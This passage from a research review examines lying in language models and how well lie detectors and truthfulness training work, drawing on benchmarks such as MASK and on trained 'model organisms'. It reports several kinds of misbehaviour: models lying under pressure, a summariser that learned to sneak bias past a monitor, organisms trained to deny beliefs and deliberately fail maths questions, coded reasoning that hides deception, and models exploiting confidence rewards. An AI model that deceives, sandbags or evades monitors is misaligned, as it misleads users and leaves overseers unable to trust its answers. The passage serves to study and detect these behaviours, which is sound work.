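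Theorem 5.2 also doesn't cover feedback based on a model's internal workings, because it concerns only rewards that depend on the model's answers and on facts the developers can observe. Friedl and colleagues name interpretability methods, which examine those workings, as a possible source of further feedback. An honest model and a simulator would give the same answers on the 1,000 snippets but arrive at them differently, so a tool that could tell the two calculations apart could let developers reward the honest model over the simulator.

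P2 applies here because such a tool has to recognise what the model believes. The engineer could fit a probe to the model's activations on her 1,000 snippets, using her own labels. But on those snippets, "this code is flawed" and "the engineer will call this code flawed" are true in exactly the same cases, so the probe could find a direction for either one and score perfectly. Unsupervised truth directions are one proposed answer. Otherwise, she needs examples where only one of the two statements is true and she knows what the model believes. Under P4, such examples are hard to get.

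## Why a lie detector is hard to validate

To test a probe, the engineer needs answers she already knows are lies, and wrong labels can distort the score in either direction. Suppose she collects 100 false answers and labels them all as lies, but in 30 of them the model was mistaken. A perfect lie detector would flag only the other 70, so she would record a true positive rate of 70 per cent. A program that recognised false statements, with no information about the model's beliefs, would flag all 100 and score 100 per cent.

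Researchers mostly determine what a model believes by comparing its answers with and without pressure, by looking for behaviour that relies on a fact it denies, or by reading the reasoning it writes before answering. Each method works only if the model also held the identified belief when it made the suspect statement.

### Asking with and without pressure

Ren and colleagues built MASK on the comparison between neutral and pressured answers. They hold back 500 of its 1,500 examples to check for overfitting to the public ones. Each example has a proposition whose answer is known (such as the US poverty rate in 2020), a prompt that gives the model a reason to misstate it, and neutral questions about it.

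The model answers once under pressure and three times without it. If the proposition can be answered yes or no, the model also answers two indirect questions. Another language model extracts the value that each reply asserts, and a program compares the values. The program records that the model has no belief if the neutral answers conflict, and records an evasion if the model dodges the question under pressure. Only a definite answer that contradicts a consistent belief counts as a lie.

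Ren and colleagues list lie rates for ten leading models of early 2025, ranging from 26.6 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63 per cent for Grok 2. In a group of 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to have more accurate beliefs but to lie more often. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and −1 when one reverses the other, was 0.87 between training computation and accuracy (whether the model's beliefs were correct) and −0.60 between training computation and honesty (the share of examples without a lie).

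This doesn't show that scale causes lying. Developers train their models differently, and Ren and colleagues attribute higher honesty scores more to those differences in training than to capability. The scoring may also contribute, because it counts a lie only where a model has a consistent belief, and larger models passed the consistency checks more often.

The researchers labelled 150 examples by hand and agreed with the automatic result 86.4 per cent of the time. They then took GPT-4o out of its assigned role and asked about its earlier answers, and its self-reports matched the labels in 83.6 per cent of cases. The self-report check works only if the model is honest once the pressure is gone. That is plausible for GPT-4o in these scenarios, but P4 casts doubt on it for a model with a reason to keep lying. Labels can also be much less stable. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*,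 Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) changed about a quarter of their labels on review, and their detectors transferred poorly to new kinds of lie.

### What can pass for a lie

Smith and colleagues argue that a model can contradict its neutral answer without deceiving anyone. Their main concern is *strategic deception*, in which a system tries to achieve something by creating a false belief. They suggest that reflexes, role-play and changed beliefs can be mistaken for it.

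They explain reflexes by comparing them with animal behaviour. A stick insect misleads predators by its shape. A dog may whine at the door when it only wants to play in the garden, because whining has got it outside before. A poker player, by contrast, bluffs because of what she expects her opponent to conclude. One way to tell whether the dog is bluffing is to see whether it keeps whining when its owner is plainly sceptical. If it does, it has probably learned a habit and isn't reasoning about what the owner thinks.

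The same doubt arises over a model that learned to summarise loan applications for another copy of itself. Training rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from disfavoured backgrounds more critically, which got the bias past the monitor. It might have planned this, or it might just have acquired a habit of harsher wording. Smith and colleagues would guess it was a habit, since the task was so narrow, but they say finding out would take further investigation.

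Defining a lie without reference to intent removes some of this difficulty, because a false statement made out of habit still counts as a lie if the model believes it is false. But suppose training has taught a model to answer wrongly whenever the user is named Alice. Its output would be the same whether it knows its answers are wrong or has come to treat the name as changing which answer is right.

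Smith and colleagues illustrate role-play with a MASK prompt that casts the model as an agent guarding classified documents beneath the White House. The President asks whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro tells him that everything is secure, but adds novelistic descriptions of its own posture and gaze. MASK would count this as a lie. Smith and colleagues doubt that the model believes it is in this situation, and a novelist who writes dialogue for a lying character isn't lying. When they asked Gemini who would be most likely to write such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. It also dropped its assigned persona almost every time they told it to stop role-playing. They concede that asking a model whether a prompt is realistic may draw its attention to the question, so its answer may not reflect what it believed beforehand.

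A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model. Gemini then said it was Qwen, contradicting what it says in other contexts. But it was very hard to talk Gemini out of the claim, and telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't have the same effect. The researchers conclude that the prompt had probably changed Gemini's belief, in which case the answer was honest. Persistence is ambiguous evidence, though, because a determined liar would persist too.

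These case studies show that an answer can't be labeled a lie just because the model contradicts it in another context. They mostly involve Google's models, and they don't establish how many published labels are wrong.

### Behaviour that uses the hidden fact

Evidence from behaviour is harder to explain away. Suppose a model says it doesn't know the user's gender, but then translates "I went to the bakery" into French using the feminine "je suis allée". This suggests that it believes the user is a woman, though one such translation could be a guess. If the model makes the same assumption across many unfamiliar tasks, a belief about the user is the more natural explanation.

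Cooney and colleagues at the AI Security Institute surveyed seven families of openly available model organisms and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. Some of their makers had checked only that the models misbehaved. Many were also built from Llama 3.3 70B, which gives unreliable reports about itself even without extra training. When asked about four hidden behaviours it didn't have, it confessed to having them on 17.5 to 20 per cent of the questions, while two Qwen models did so on at most 2.5 per cent.

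Their survey included *Liars' Bench*, a 2025 collection of lies that models were prompted or trained to tell. Existing detectors had scored close to chance on it in many settings. *Liars' Bench* did test whether some of the models trained to lie held the intended beliefs. One was meant to believe that the user was male and to deny knowing it. On new questions that depended on the user's gender without asking about it directly, the model assumed the user was a man 49 per cent of the time.

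Another part of Liars' Bench pressures a model to answer a dangerous question wrongly. If the model gets the question right in harmless contexts, its wrong answer counts as a lie. Cooney and colleagues had another model check the answer key for Llama's responses, which disagreed with it on 34 per cent of the supposed lies and 13 per cent of the supposedly honest answers. Where the key is wrong, a "lie" may be a correct answer. Cooney and colleagues were unsure how much this had affected earlier results.

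### Written reasoning as evidence

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. If a model writes that it knows the user is a woman and should deny it, and then denies it, the answer can be labelled a lie with fair confidence. Smith and colleagues accept this kind of evidence for current models, but they warn against assuming that an answer is honest because the written reasoning doesn't mention deception. A dataset labelled on that assumption would count every lie the model didn't reason about in writing as an honest answer, and a detector that did well on it might only have learned to recognise talk of deception. Smith and colleagues add that more capable models may deceive without saying so in their reasoning, for example by writing it in a coded form, and labels based on the reasoning would then miss those lies.

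Cooney and colleagues used both behaviour and reasoning to build 13 organisms with better-supported beliefs. They designed seven hidden behaviours, such as believing that the user is a woman, inventing academic citations, or deliberately failing mathematics questions asked in English. For each, they wrote a prompt describing the behaviour, with instructions to reason about it openly but deny it in the answer. They collected responses to about 2,000 questions, had another model tidy them up, removed the prompt, and fine-tuned two Qwen models on the results. One of the 14 fine-tuned models didn't lie consistently enough to use.

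The researchers then discarded any test response whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief. The organisms had trained on examples of such reasoning and might have learned to write it without relying on it, so the researchers also gave some of them unfamiliar tasks that drew on the belief indirectly. The organisms with a belief about gender acted on it in 60 per cent of cases for the older Qwen model and 78 per cent for the newer one. The organisms that failed mathematics questions reasoned about doing so on 94 per cent of new problems. A perfect score was unlikely because an organism could often answer reasonably without using the belief.

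The collection is still biased, because researchers must expose an organism's belief somehow to show that it is lying. The collection can therefore contain only lies that at least one method can detect, and the lies that worry people most might be ones no current method would expose.

### Prompted lies and trained lies

Cooney and colleagues first tested four detectors on 31 openly available models, ranging from 2 billion to a trillion parameters. The models were following instructions to lie or be honest about trivia. The researchers kept only the questions that a model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. They measured *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of lies flagged and the share of honest answers not flagged. Guessing scores 0.5, and the invented detector from the opening section would score 0.8 at its looser threshold.

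All four detectors did better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71. The researchers don't take this as evidence about lies that come from training. Some of the prompts involved role-play, so some of the supposed lies may not have been lies.

On the trained organisms, the three detectors that don't read the written reasoning did much worse. The table gives their median results.

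| Detector | What it uses | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained organisms | AUROC, trained organisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | Activations during the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | Activations when the model replies to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated-questions classifier | Probabilities of "yes" and "no" on 50 other questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.62 |

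With an AUROC of 0.75, the Apollo probe still scored a randomly chosen lie above a randomly chosen honest answer about 75 per cent of the time. Much of its failure therefore seems to come from the threshold, which the researchers set so that the probe would flag 1 per cent of ordinary replies.

In a follow-up test, only one detector's results supported the idea that training had hidden the lies. The researchers gave an ordinary Qwen model the secret about the user's gender in a prompt instead of through training. The Apollo probe and the unrelated-questions classifier still scored about 0.5, so they seem to have trouble with this kind of lie however it arises. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its decline.

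The fourth detector was a language model that read the whole transcript, including the reasoning, and judged whether the answer was a lie. It scored 0.82 on the trained organisms. But the researchers had excluded every response whose reasoning didn't reveal the belief, which favoured a detector that could read the reasoning. The score is therefore weak evidence of how well it would do on a model that lies without writing about it.

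### How much a detector would have to achieve

The Apollo probe follows earlier work by Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*. They fitted one version to contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive, and another to simple role-play scenarios. Their main result was that a probe caught at least 96 per cent of lies while flagging 1 per cent of honest answers. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this only by copying an apparent error in the released code. The paper describes scoring each reply by the average score of its pieces of text, then setting the threshold so that 1 per cent of calibration replies exceed it. The code instead set the threshold using the pooled scores of all the individual pieces. With the threshold corrected, the probe caught 73.2 per cent of the role-play lies. The correction doesn't affect the AUROC.

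The effect of such figures on the "strong hope", that a detector could support confident claims about a model's beliefs, is easiest to see at the bank. Suppose the engineer starts with a 20 per cent suspicion that the model knows of a flaw and would deny it, and that otherwise its denial would be honest. Her detector flags 35 per cent of such lies and 5 per cent of honest denials, for a balanced accuracy of 0.65. If it doesn't flag the model's "no", the chance that the model is lying becomes

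0.2 × 0.65 / (0.2 × 0.65 + 0.8 × 0.95) ≈ 0.15

Her suspicion has fallen only from 20 per cent to about 15. To lower it to 5 per cent at the same false-alarm rate, the detector would have to catch 80 per cent of these lies, and she would need good evidence that it did.

Cooney and colleagues conclude that the strong hope is well out of reach for current methods. They consider the "weak hope", in which a detector is one auditing tool among several, more plausible. A flag from this detector would raise the engineer's suspicion from 20 per cent to about 64 per cent, which is a good reason to look at the code again. A detector used this way is also easier to validate. A team could plant a harmful behaviour and test whether the detector helps auditors find it, without proving what the model believed.

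### A probe fitted only to truthful answers

Even with correct labels, a probe may not measure what its name suggests. The engineer's probe could not distinguish "this code is flawed" from "the engineer will call this code flawed", because the two were true of the same snippets. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) studies a similar ambiguity in a game simple enough to analyse exactly.

The model's prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1. A user who claims to be an ally or a rival then asks for it. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. The letters that stand for 0 and 1 change from trial to trial, so a probe can't succeed just by predicting which letter comes next.

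| Secret bit | User | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | ally | 0 |
| 1 | ally | 1 |
| 0 | rival | 1 |
| 1 | rival | 0 |

Suppose a researcher fits a probe to the ally trials, using the secret bit as the label. She would get exactly the same probe if she used the prescribed answer instead, because the two labels are identical on those trials. She therefore can't tell from this data which one the probe tracks.

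On the rival trials, the label for the truth is always the opposite of the label for the prescribed answer. The probe's AUROC for the truth is the chance that it scores a random rival trial where the bit is 1 higher than one where the bit is 0, with ties counted as half. For the prescribed answer, the comparison is reversed, so the two AUROCs must add up to one. An AUROC of 0.006 for the truth is therefore also an AUROC of 0.994 for the prescribed answer.

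Jayabahu found a value this extreme in Gemma-2-9B, after reward training had taught it to give false answers on every rival trial in the test. At the network's last layer, probes fitted to ally trials averaged 0.006 on rival trials across three training runs. The secret bit was still readable, since probes fitted to a mixture of ally and rival trials, with the bit as the label, scored 1.000 on the same rival activations. The low score alone therefore doesn't show that the model had learned to hide the truth or stopped representing it. The mixed probes can't have been reading the prescribed answer instead of the secret bit, because the two differ on half the examples used to fit them.

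The algebra doesn't determine whether a probe will track the truth. Two other models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, learned to give rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, and probes fitted to their ally trials scored 0.815 and 0.969 for truth. Testing a probe on additional truthful answers doesn't help predict this either. In another experiment with Llama-3.1-8B, one probe was fitted to trials with the same wording of the instructions as the test trials, and another to trials with a different wording. Both classified every new ally trial correctly, but on the same rival trials the first scored 0.080 and the second 0.986.

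Mixed fitting requires deceptive cases in which the truth is already labelled. The game supplies these automatically, but a developer who has never caught her model lying has none. The mixed probes also had about twice as many training examples as the ally-only probes, and Jayabahu didn't run a comparison with equal numbers, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from separating the labels.

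The study also uses only one game, with one-letter answers. Because the prompt states the bit, the probe may be reading a stored copy of the prompt rather than anything resembling a belief. Jayabahu tested this with a version in which the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities. In Gemma, mixed probes could read a stated bit by layer 4, but when the model had to work the bit out, they stayed at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 later. This counts against simple copying, but no model reliably deceived rivals in this version. The study doesn't show that the ambiguity caused probes to fail in other papers.

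### High scores without access to beliefs

The best recent results come from Aletheia's Quest, a lie-detection competition that the research groups Cadenza Labs and the National Deep Inference Fabric held in July 2026. Teams could use the conversation alone or the model's internals as well. EleutherAI, a research organisation that took part, reported that the leading team reached an AUROC of about 0.95 with conversations alone and 0.97 with internals. EleutherAI's own entries scored 0.926 and 0.945. These scores are from validation data, and the organisers planned to decide the final ranking on a hidden test set.

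The scores look far better than those on the trained organisms, but many of the competition's lies concerned facts that another model could check. EleutherAI's main method had a separate, smaller model answer the question and then look for false claims in the tested model's reply. Its entry made little use of activation probes. When the team later tested five linear probes on a wider range of datasets, each probe scored significantly below chance on at least one dataset.

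EleutherAI also showed how a judge could do well with no evidence from the suspect. The team chose 60 trivia questions that Gemma 3 27B reliably answered correctly and 60 that it reliably got wrong, and attached the same reply to all of them: "I'm sorry, I don't know the answer to that one." The reply was a lie for the first 60 questions and honest for the rest. Three judge models still achieved AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.76. Predicting lies only from whether a judge could answer the question itself gave about 0.82, because models learn from similar text and tend to know the same things. A judge that couldn't find the flaw in the bank's code would have no such clue, and might take the model's lie for an honest "no".

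## Training for truthfulness in place of honesty

Where a person or program can check a model's answers, developers can reward it for true ones regardless of what it believes, which contradicts P2. *Truthful AI* proposes standards and institutions for judging AI systems by whether their statements are true, and more recent work has produced methods for training them to meet the same criterion.

### Negligent falsehoods

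Nobody, including the people who would enforce a truth standard, knows every truth, so *Truthful AI* proposes that AI systems avoid *negligent falsehoods*. A statement is a negligent falsehood if it is unacceptably likely to be false and an AI system could feasibly have recognised this, whatever the system's reason for making it.

Suppose an AI sales model claims that a hat blocks almost all ultraviolet light, when it blocks only UVB. The claim is negligent if nearly all similar AI systems would have given a more accurate answer or said they didn't know. If there aren't enough similar systems, evaluators could score the claim's accuracy from 0 to 1 and train a benchmark group of AI systems to predict such scores. The claim would be negligent if both the evaluators' score and the benchmark group's prediction fell below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.3, a claim that evaluators score at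 0.05 is negligent if the benchmark group predicts 0.1. It isn't negligent if the group predicts 0.8, because the benchmark systems also failed to detect the error.

The comparison ignores how capable the particular system is, so that a company can't excuse falsehoods by deploying a weak model. But if only the bank's model is capable enough to understand the flaw, the benchmark systems would also call the code safe, and the model's lie might not count as negligent.

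The proposal needs a certification body to test systems before release and an adjudication body to investigate complaints afterwards. Certification requires large samples, because if a system states a negligent falsehood in one answer out of 1,000, a sample of 3,000 answers would still contain none about 5 per cent of the time. *Truthful AI* therefore suggests cheap automated checks for most statements and thorough investigations, perhaps with expert panels or juries, for a few. On disputed questions, such as how minimum wages affect employment, evaluators would penalise overconfident claims and allow tentative ones on either side.

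The paper presents political capture as the main risk of these institutions, since whoever controls the official judgement of truth could use it for censorship or propaganda. AI companies face a smaller version of the same problem when they choose which sources to trust in training.

### Why not require honesty?

*Truthful AI* recommends testing for honesty during certification but argues against relying on honesty alone. A developer could evade an honesty standard by building a system whose beliefs nobody can identify. In a network of connected AI systems, it might also be unclear whose beliefs matter, as when a company's spokesperson sincerely repeats something her colleagues know is false.

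Another objection is that even a perfect lie detector wouldn't guarantee accurate answers, because a model could develop a *strategic delusion*. Suppose training rewards the sales model for selling hats and uses such a detector to penalise anything it says without believing it. The model could satisfy both requirements by coming to believe that the hat blocks almost all ultraviolet light. A developer might even arrange for it to hold this belief only while talking to customers. The detector would find no lies, but evaluators who checked the hat would still reject the claim.

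A company could also satisfy a truth standard while misleading people with carefully selected facts. *Truthful AI* proposes countering this with follow-up questions. A customer considering a hat could ask the model whether she would change her mind if she researched it for a day. To keep misleading her, the model would have to state a falsehood or refuse to answer, and a refusal would look suspicious. This approach works only if evaluators can check the model's answers.

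### Rewards that depend on the facts

One way to train for truth is to check answers against documents. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes a method that retrieves the documents most relevant to an answer and gives a reward of 1 if they support everything in it, or 0 otherwise. This encourages short answers. If each claim independently has a 95 per cent chance of being right, an answer with 20 claims has a 36 per cent chance of earning the reward, while one with five claims has a 77 per cent chance. The method also penalises the model for drifting too far from its original behaviour, which should help keep its answers useful.

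Programs can provide the reward for code and mathematics by running the model's code against tests, comparing its final answer with a known solution, or verifying each step of a proof written in a formal language. Formal proof gives the strongest guarantee, but only for the statement as formalised, so someone still has to confirm that it expresses the intended claim. Tests are weaker because they cover only the cases someone thought to include.

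### Scoring stated confidence

These rewards treat an answer as right or wrong, while a model's belief may be somewhere in between. Proper scoring rules, which forecasters use to elicit real probabilities, can handle these cases. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, combined one such rule with a reward for correctness. Let c be 1 if the checker marks the answer correct and 0 if not, and let q be the model's stated confidence. The reward is

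c − (q − c)²

The squared term is the *Brier score*, which penalises confident errors most. If the answer has a probability p of being correct, the average reward works out as p² − (q − p)². It is highest when q equals p. Here are the rewards for an answer that is 70 per cent likely to be correct:

| Stated confidence | Reward if correct | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.45 |
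| 70% | 0.91 | −0.49 | 0.49 |
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.40 |

When the model states its confidence accurately, its average reward is p², so it also maximizes this average by choosing the answer most likely to be correct.

The reward for correctness is essential. If training used the Brier penalty alone, the model could get a perfect score by giving an answer it knew was wrong and stating zero confidence in it.

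Some proper scoring rules leave this loophole open even with the correctness reward. If developers replace the Brier penalty with the logarithmic one used in pretraining, a model earns about −0.07 on average for stating 60 per cent confidence in an answer that is 60 per cent likely to be correct. It could earn 0 by deliberately giving a wrong answer and stating zero confidence. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports that models exploit confidence rewards on practical datasets too.

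Damani and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters on questions that required information from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two-thirds of the examples, so that the model often had good reason to be uncertain. They measured *calibration error* by sorting answers into ten groups by stated confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group. The calibration error was 0.37 with right-or-wrong rewards and 0.03 with the combined reward, while accuracy was almost the same (63.0 and 62.1 per cent, respectively).

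The improvement partly carried over to six other sets of questions. The average calibration error there was 0.21 with the combined reward, 0.46 with right-or-wrong rewards, and 0.40 for the original model. A probe fitted to the activations of the model trained on right-or-wrong rewards had an error of 0.38, which was worse than that of the confidences stated by the model trained with the combined reward. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the same reward and also uses the confidence a model expresses while reasoning.

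A model can be well calibrated without reporting its belief on each question. A model that was right 62 per cent of the time could state 62 per cent confidence in every answer and be perfectly calibrated. The trained model's confidence was more informative than that, but it separated correct answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.69. On unfamiliar questions, the model also sometimes gave conflicting answers whose stated probabilities added to more than 100 per cent.

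### When guessing pays

Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", without asking how confident the model is. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, point out that guessing can then raise a model's score but never lower it. They argue that this is one reason models keep *hallucinating*, or producing plausible falsehoods. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined used right-or-wrong grading and gave no credit for admitting uncertainty.

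They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. At a threshold of 0.75, the formula gives a penalty of 3, although the paper gives it as 2. With a penalty of 3, an answer that has probability p of being right scores p − 3(1 − p) on average, which is positive only if p is above 0.75.

| Chance that the best guess is right | Average score, right-or-wrong grading | Average score, penalty of 3 | "I don't know" |
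|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | −2.60 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.60 | −0.60 | 0 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0 |

The first row shows how grading can affect honesty as well as accuracy. Suppose a model considers one date of birth only 10 per cent likely to be correct, and every other date even less likely. Right-or-wrong grading rewards it for stating the first date as a fact. That answer is honest under the best-guess definition used by Friedl and colleagues, but it is close to an ordinary lie because the model considers it 90 per cent likely to be wrong.

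Kalai and colleagues want each question to state the penalty for a wrong answer, so that a model can guess freely when the penalty is low and hold back when it is high. The Nature version of their work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), calls such tests "open-rubric" evaluations. It recommends adapting existing benchmarks in this way because separate hallucination tests rarely appear on the leaderboards that developers compete on.

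### What training has achieved

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained models with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for declining to answer and −1 for a wrong answer, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.5. The results below are for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on factual questions with retrieved documents provided. The last column is 100% minus the percentages of correct and wrong answers.

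| Training | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Declining treated the same as a wrong answer | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Rewards of 1, 0 and −1 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

The right-or-wrong reward produced the most correct answers but almost eliminated "I don't know". The three-part reward lowered accuracy by 3.7 points and halved the number of errors. When the model had no documents to consult, training reduced its accuracy slightly, from 40.1 to 38.7 per cent, and its errors from 44.5 to 16.3 per cent, so it had mainly learned when not to answer.

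This training can also make a model decline to answer too often. Wei and colleagues' algorithm samples several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If every sampled answer is "I don't know", they all score the same and the model learns nothing from the question. *KARL* (2026) reports that, for this reason, fixed rewards of this kind can make a model decline constantly.

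Early work on truthfulness relied heavily on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions. Newer tests often use obscure questions and count refusals separately. One of them, AA-Omniscience, from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2025), adds a point for a correct answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and gives zero for a refusal. Scores range from −100 to 100. According to *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards for coding, visual puzzles*, the test has 6,000 expert-level questions, and GPT-5.5 gave more correct answers than its peers but also answered wrongly more often. It scored 20, behind Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 33. In a later listing from Artificial Analysis, GPT-6 Astra led with 44, and the most accurate model, Claude Fable 5.1, answered 67 per cent of the questions correctly.

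The firm also reports a hallucination rate, which is a model's wrong answers as a share of its wrong answers and refusals combined. Its Artificial Analysis listing gives Google's Gemini 4 Argon a rate of 4 per cent. If a model got 60 per cent of 6,000 questions right, a rate of 4 per cent would mean 96 wrong answers and 2,304 refusals. But a model can have a low rate without knowing much. The earlier listing gave the lowest rate, 1 per cent, to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that probably declined most of the questions.

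None of these results directly measures honesty, which is why MASK scores it separately from accuracy.

### Mistakes, true lies and hidden flaws

Training for truth penalises a model for honestly mistaking an unsafe bridge for a safe one. An engineer who asks the model whether the bridge is safe probably wants that, because she is asking about the bridge and a sincere wrong answer could still get someone killed. Scoring the model's stated confidence makes the penalty more proportionate. If the penalty is the square of that confidence, a model that wrongly said "safe" with 60 per cent confidence would lose 0.36, while one that was 95 per cent confident would lose about 0.90.

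But the penalty may not correct the model's belief. The model might learn that bridges of this type are unsafe, or it might only learn that the expected answer is "unsafe". If it gives the new answer but still sends lorries across the bridge when it plans their routes, training has replaced an honest mistake with a dishonest answer that happens to be true. Checking only the answer can't distinguish this from a real correction.

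That lie then earns the full reward. A reliable checker normally gives the model a reason to report its best guess, but not when the model expects the checker to mark that guess wrong. Suppose the checker uses a medical textbook, and the model wrongly doubts the textbook's figure for a dose. The model gets more reward for repeating the figure than for saying what it believes. The patient gets the right dose, but the model learns to repeat the textbook, even when it correctly recognises that the textbook is wrong.

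Proper scoring rules don't remove this incentive, because they reward a model for stating the probability that the *checker* will mark its answer correct. The bank's model might assign a 10 per cent probability to its code being free of flaws and a 95 per cent probability to the code passing the tests. If the answer "no flaws" is marked correct whenever the code passes, the model maximises its expected reward by stating 95 per cent confidence in that answer. Better checkers narrow the gap between the two probabilities, but the reward still depends on the checker's verdict.

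If nobody can find the flaw in a false claim, evaluators have no reliable verdict to use as a reward. *Truthful AI* notes that they must then either penalise claims they can't verify and lose the benefit of the model's superior knowledge, or accept those claims and let the model lie freely. The paper considers it very unclear whether training on questions people can check would make a model truthful on the rest. Debate is one proposal for helping people check harder claims.

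Rewarding "I don't know" doesn't solve the problem either, because the reply gets zero points whether or not the model knows the answer. A model that hides its knowledge misses out on points only if someone can mark the question. In EleutherAI's trivia experiment, a checker who knew only the correct answers couldn't have told which "I don't know" replies were lies.

### Questions about the model itself

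When a model makes a claim about its own beliefs, checking whether the claim is true requires finding out what the model believes. "I believe this code is safe," for example, is true only if the model believes the code is safe. P2 therefore applies in full to such claims.

Questions about aims may be harder still. Suppose the engineer asks whether the model is trying to keep flaws hidden, and it says no. If it has such an aim without recognising it, the answer is honest but false. The engineer would need to know the model's actual aims to check whether the answer is true, and what the model believes about them to check whether it is honest. If training rewards the answer "I have no hidden aims" because it sounds right, a model with hidden aims gets the same reward as one without them.

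*Truthful AI* calls these *self-regarding* statements. It expects that evaluators without reliable ways to read a model's internals will have only indirect evidence, such as whether the model's actions fit its claims, and that this will often be insufficient. It suggests asking questions whose answers are easier to check publicly, such as whether a named firm of auditors would judge that the model had misled the user in the last three minutes. If the auditors have published enough judgements, other people can assess the model's reply.

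The engineer could similarly ask the model to predict its own behaviour. The answer to "Would you delete the audit log if you had access to it?" is easier to check than the answer to "Do you want to avoid oversight?", because she can give a copy of the model access to a test log and see whether the copy deletes it. Such tests can expose aims that affect behaviour under test conditions, but they reveal little about an aim the model would act on only when sure nobody was watching.

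### Are capable models honest exactly when they are truthful?

One reply to these difficulties is that they will disappear as models improve. A model that never holds a false belief can't make an honest mistake or tell a lie that happens to be true. *Truthful AI* says that a fully truthful system is almost guaranteed to be honest, and Friedl and colleagues prove that honest and truthful policies are the same for capable enough models when the available information is enough to determine the answer.

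The reply is somewhat convincing for well-understood questions with clear answers, where training for truth and training for honesty may already favour the same answers. It is less convincing for other questions. Even the most accurate model on AA-Omniscience answered only 67 per cent of the questions correctly. Greater capability also can't supply information that nobody has yet, such as next year's weather.

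The reply is most plausible for the bank's model, which knows about the flaw. Its honest answer and the true answer are both "yes", so the engineer doesn't have to choose between rewarding honesty and rewarding truthfulness. But she still can't tell that she should reward "yes". An equally capable evaluation simulator that knew about the same flaw would tell her that the code is safe.

If the model's beliefs about code are almost always correct, they are the best available evidence of whether the code is safe. If the engineer could read them reliably, she would have the label she needs to train for truth. P2 therefore applies again when she trains for truth on the questions where she most needs that label.

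## What pretraining teaches a model about truth

No evaluator rewards a model's answers during pretraining, so if the model learns to separate true statements from false ones at that stage, it does so before an evaluator's blind spots can shape its answers. Honesty training might then only have to connect those answers to a distinction the model already makes. How much this would help the engineer at the bank depends on what the model has learned to track and whether its answers tend to reflect it.

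### Why predicting text might reward tracking truth

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) argue in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that a system can track the truth as a means to some other goal. They are replying to sceptics who argue that a language model can't know anything because it only predicts sequences. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, and humans still ended up with many true beliefs. Tracking facts similarly helps a model predict text. If a diarist writes that she took the night train to the capital of Italy, a model that has learned that the capital is Rome will be better at predicting where she had breakfast.

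That incentive covers only the facts that writers get right. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose another that applies even to unreliable text. They suggest that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false near false. For example, a page that claims the moon landing was a hoax is more likely to call the Earth flat. A model that recognises the first claim as false can therefore predict the second one better.

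Their evidence from real text is thin. They used 2,913 news articles in which annotators had marked about 2.1 per cent of the events with a definite label as certainly false. In 0.09 per cent of pairs of events from the same article, both events had that mark, which is about twice the rate expected by chance. But annotations of this kind record how an article presents an event, so "certainly false" would cover a concert that the article correctly reports as cancelled. The figures therefore show that denials cluster within articles, but false claims may not.

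### Truth, common opinion and the writer's opinion

A model that separates true statements from false ones could be tracking truth, what people commonly assert, or what the writer of the text it is reading would assert. Testing the model on simple facts can't show which of these it tracks. For example, "Paris is in France" is true, people often say it, and almost any writer would agree with it.

A better test needs a popular misconception and an unreliable author. Suppose a self-help pamphlet claims that ordinary people use only 3 per cent of their brains, while most other text on the subject repeats the myth that they use 10 per cent. A later sentence in the pamphlet begins "A healthy adult uses".

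| Ending of the sentence | True? | Commonly asserted? | What this writer would assert? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "nearly all of the brain" | yes | no | no |
| "10 per cent of the brain" | no | yes | no |
| "3 per cent of the brain" | no | no | yes |

The model's next words wouldn't show which of the three accounts is right, because a model that predicts the pamphlet well would output "3 per cent" under any of them. An experimenter would have to complete the sentence all three ways and see which version a candidate truth direction ranked highest. Even if that were the true version, the direction might be tracking what neuroscientists assert rather than what is true.

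### What tests on true and false statements rule out

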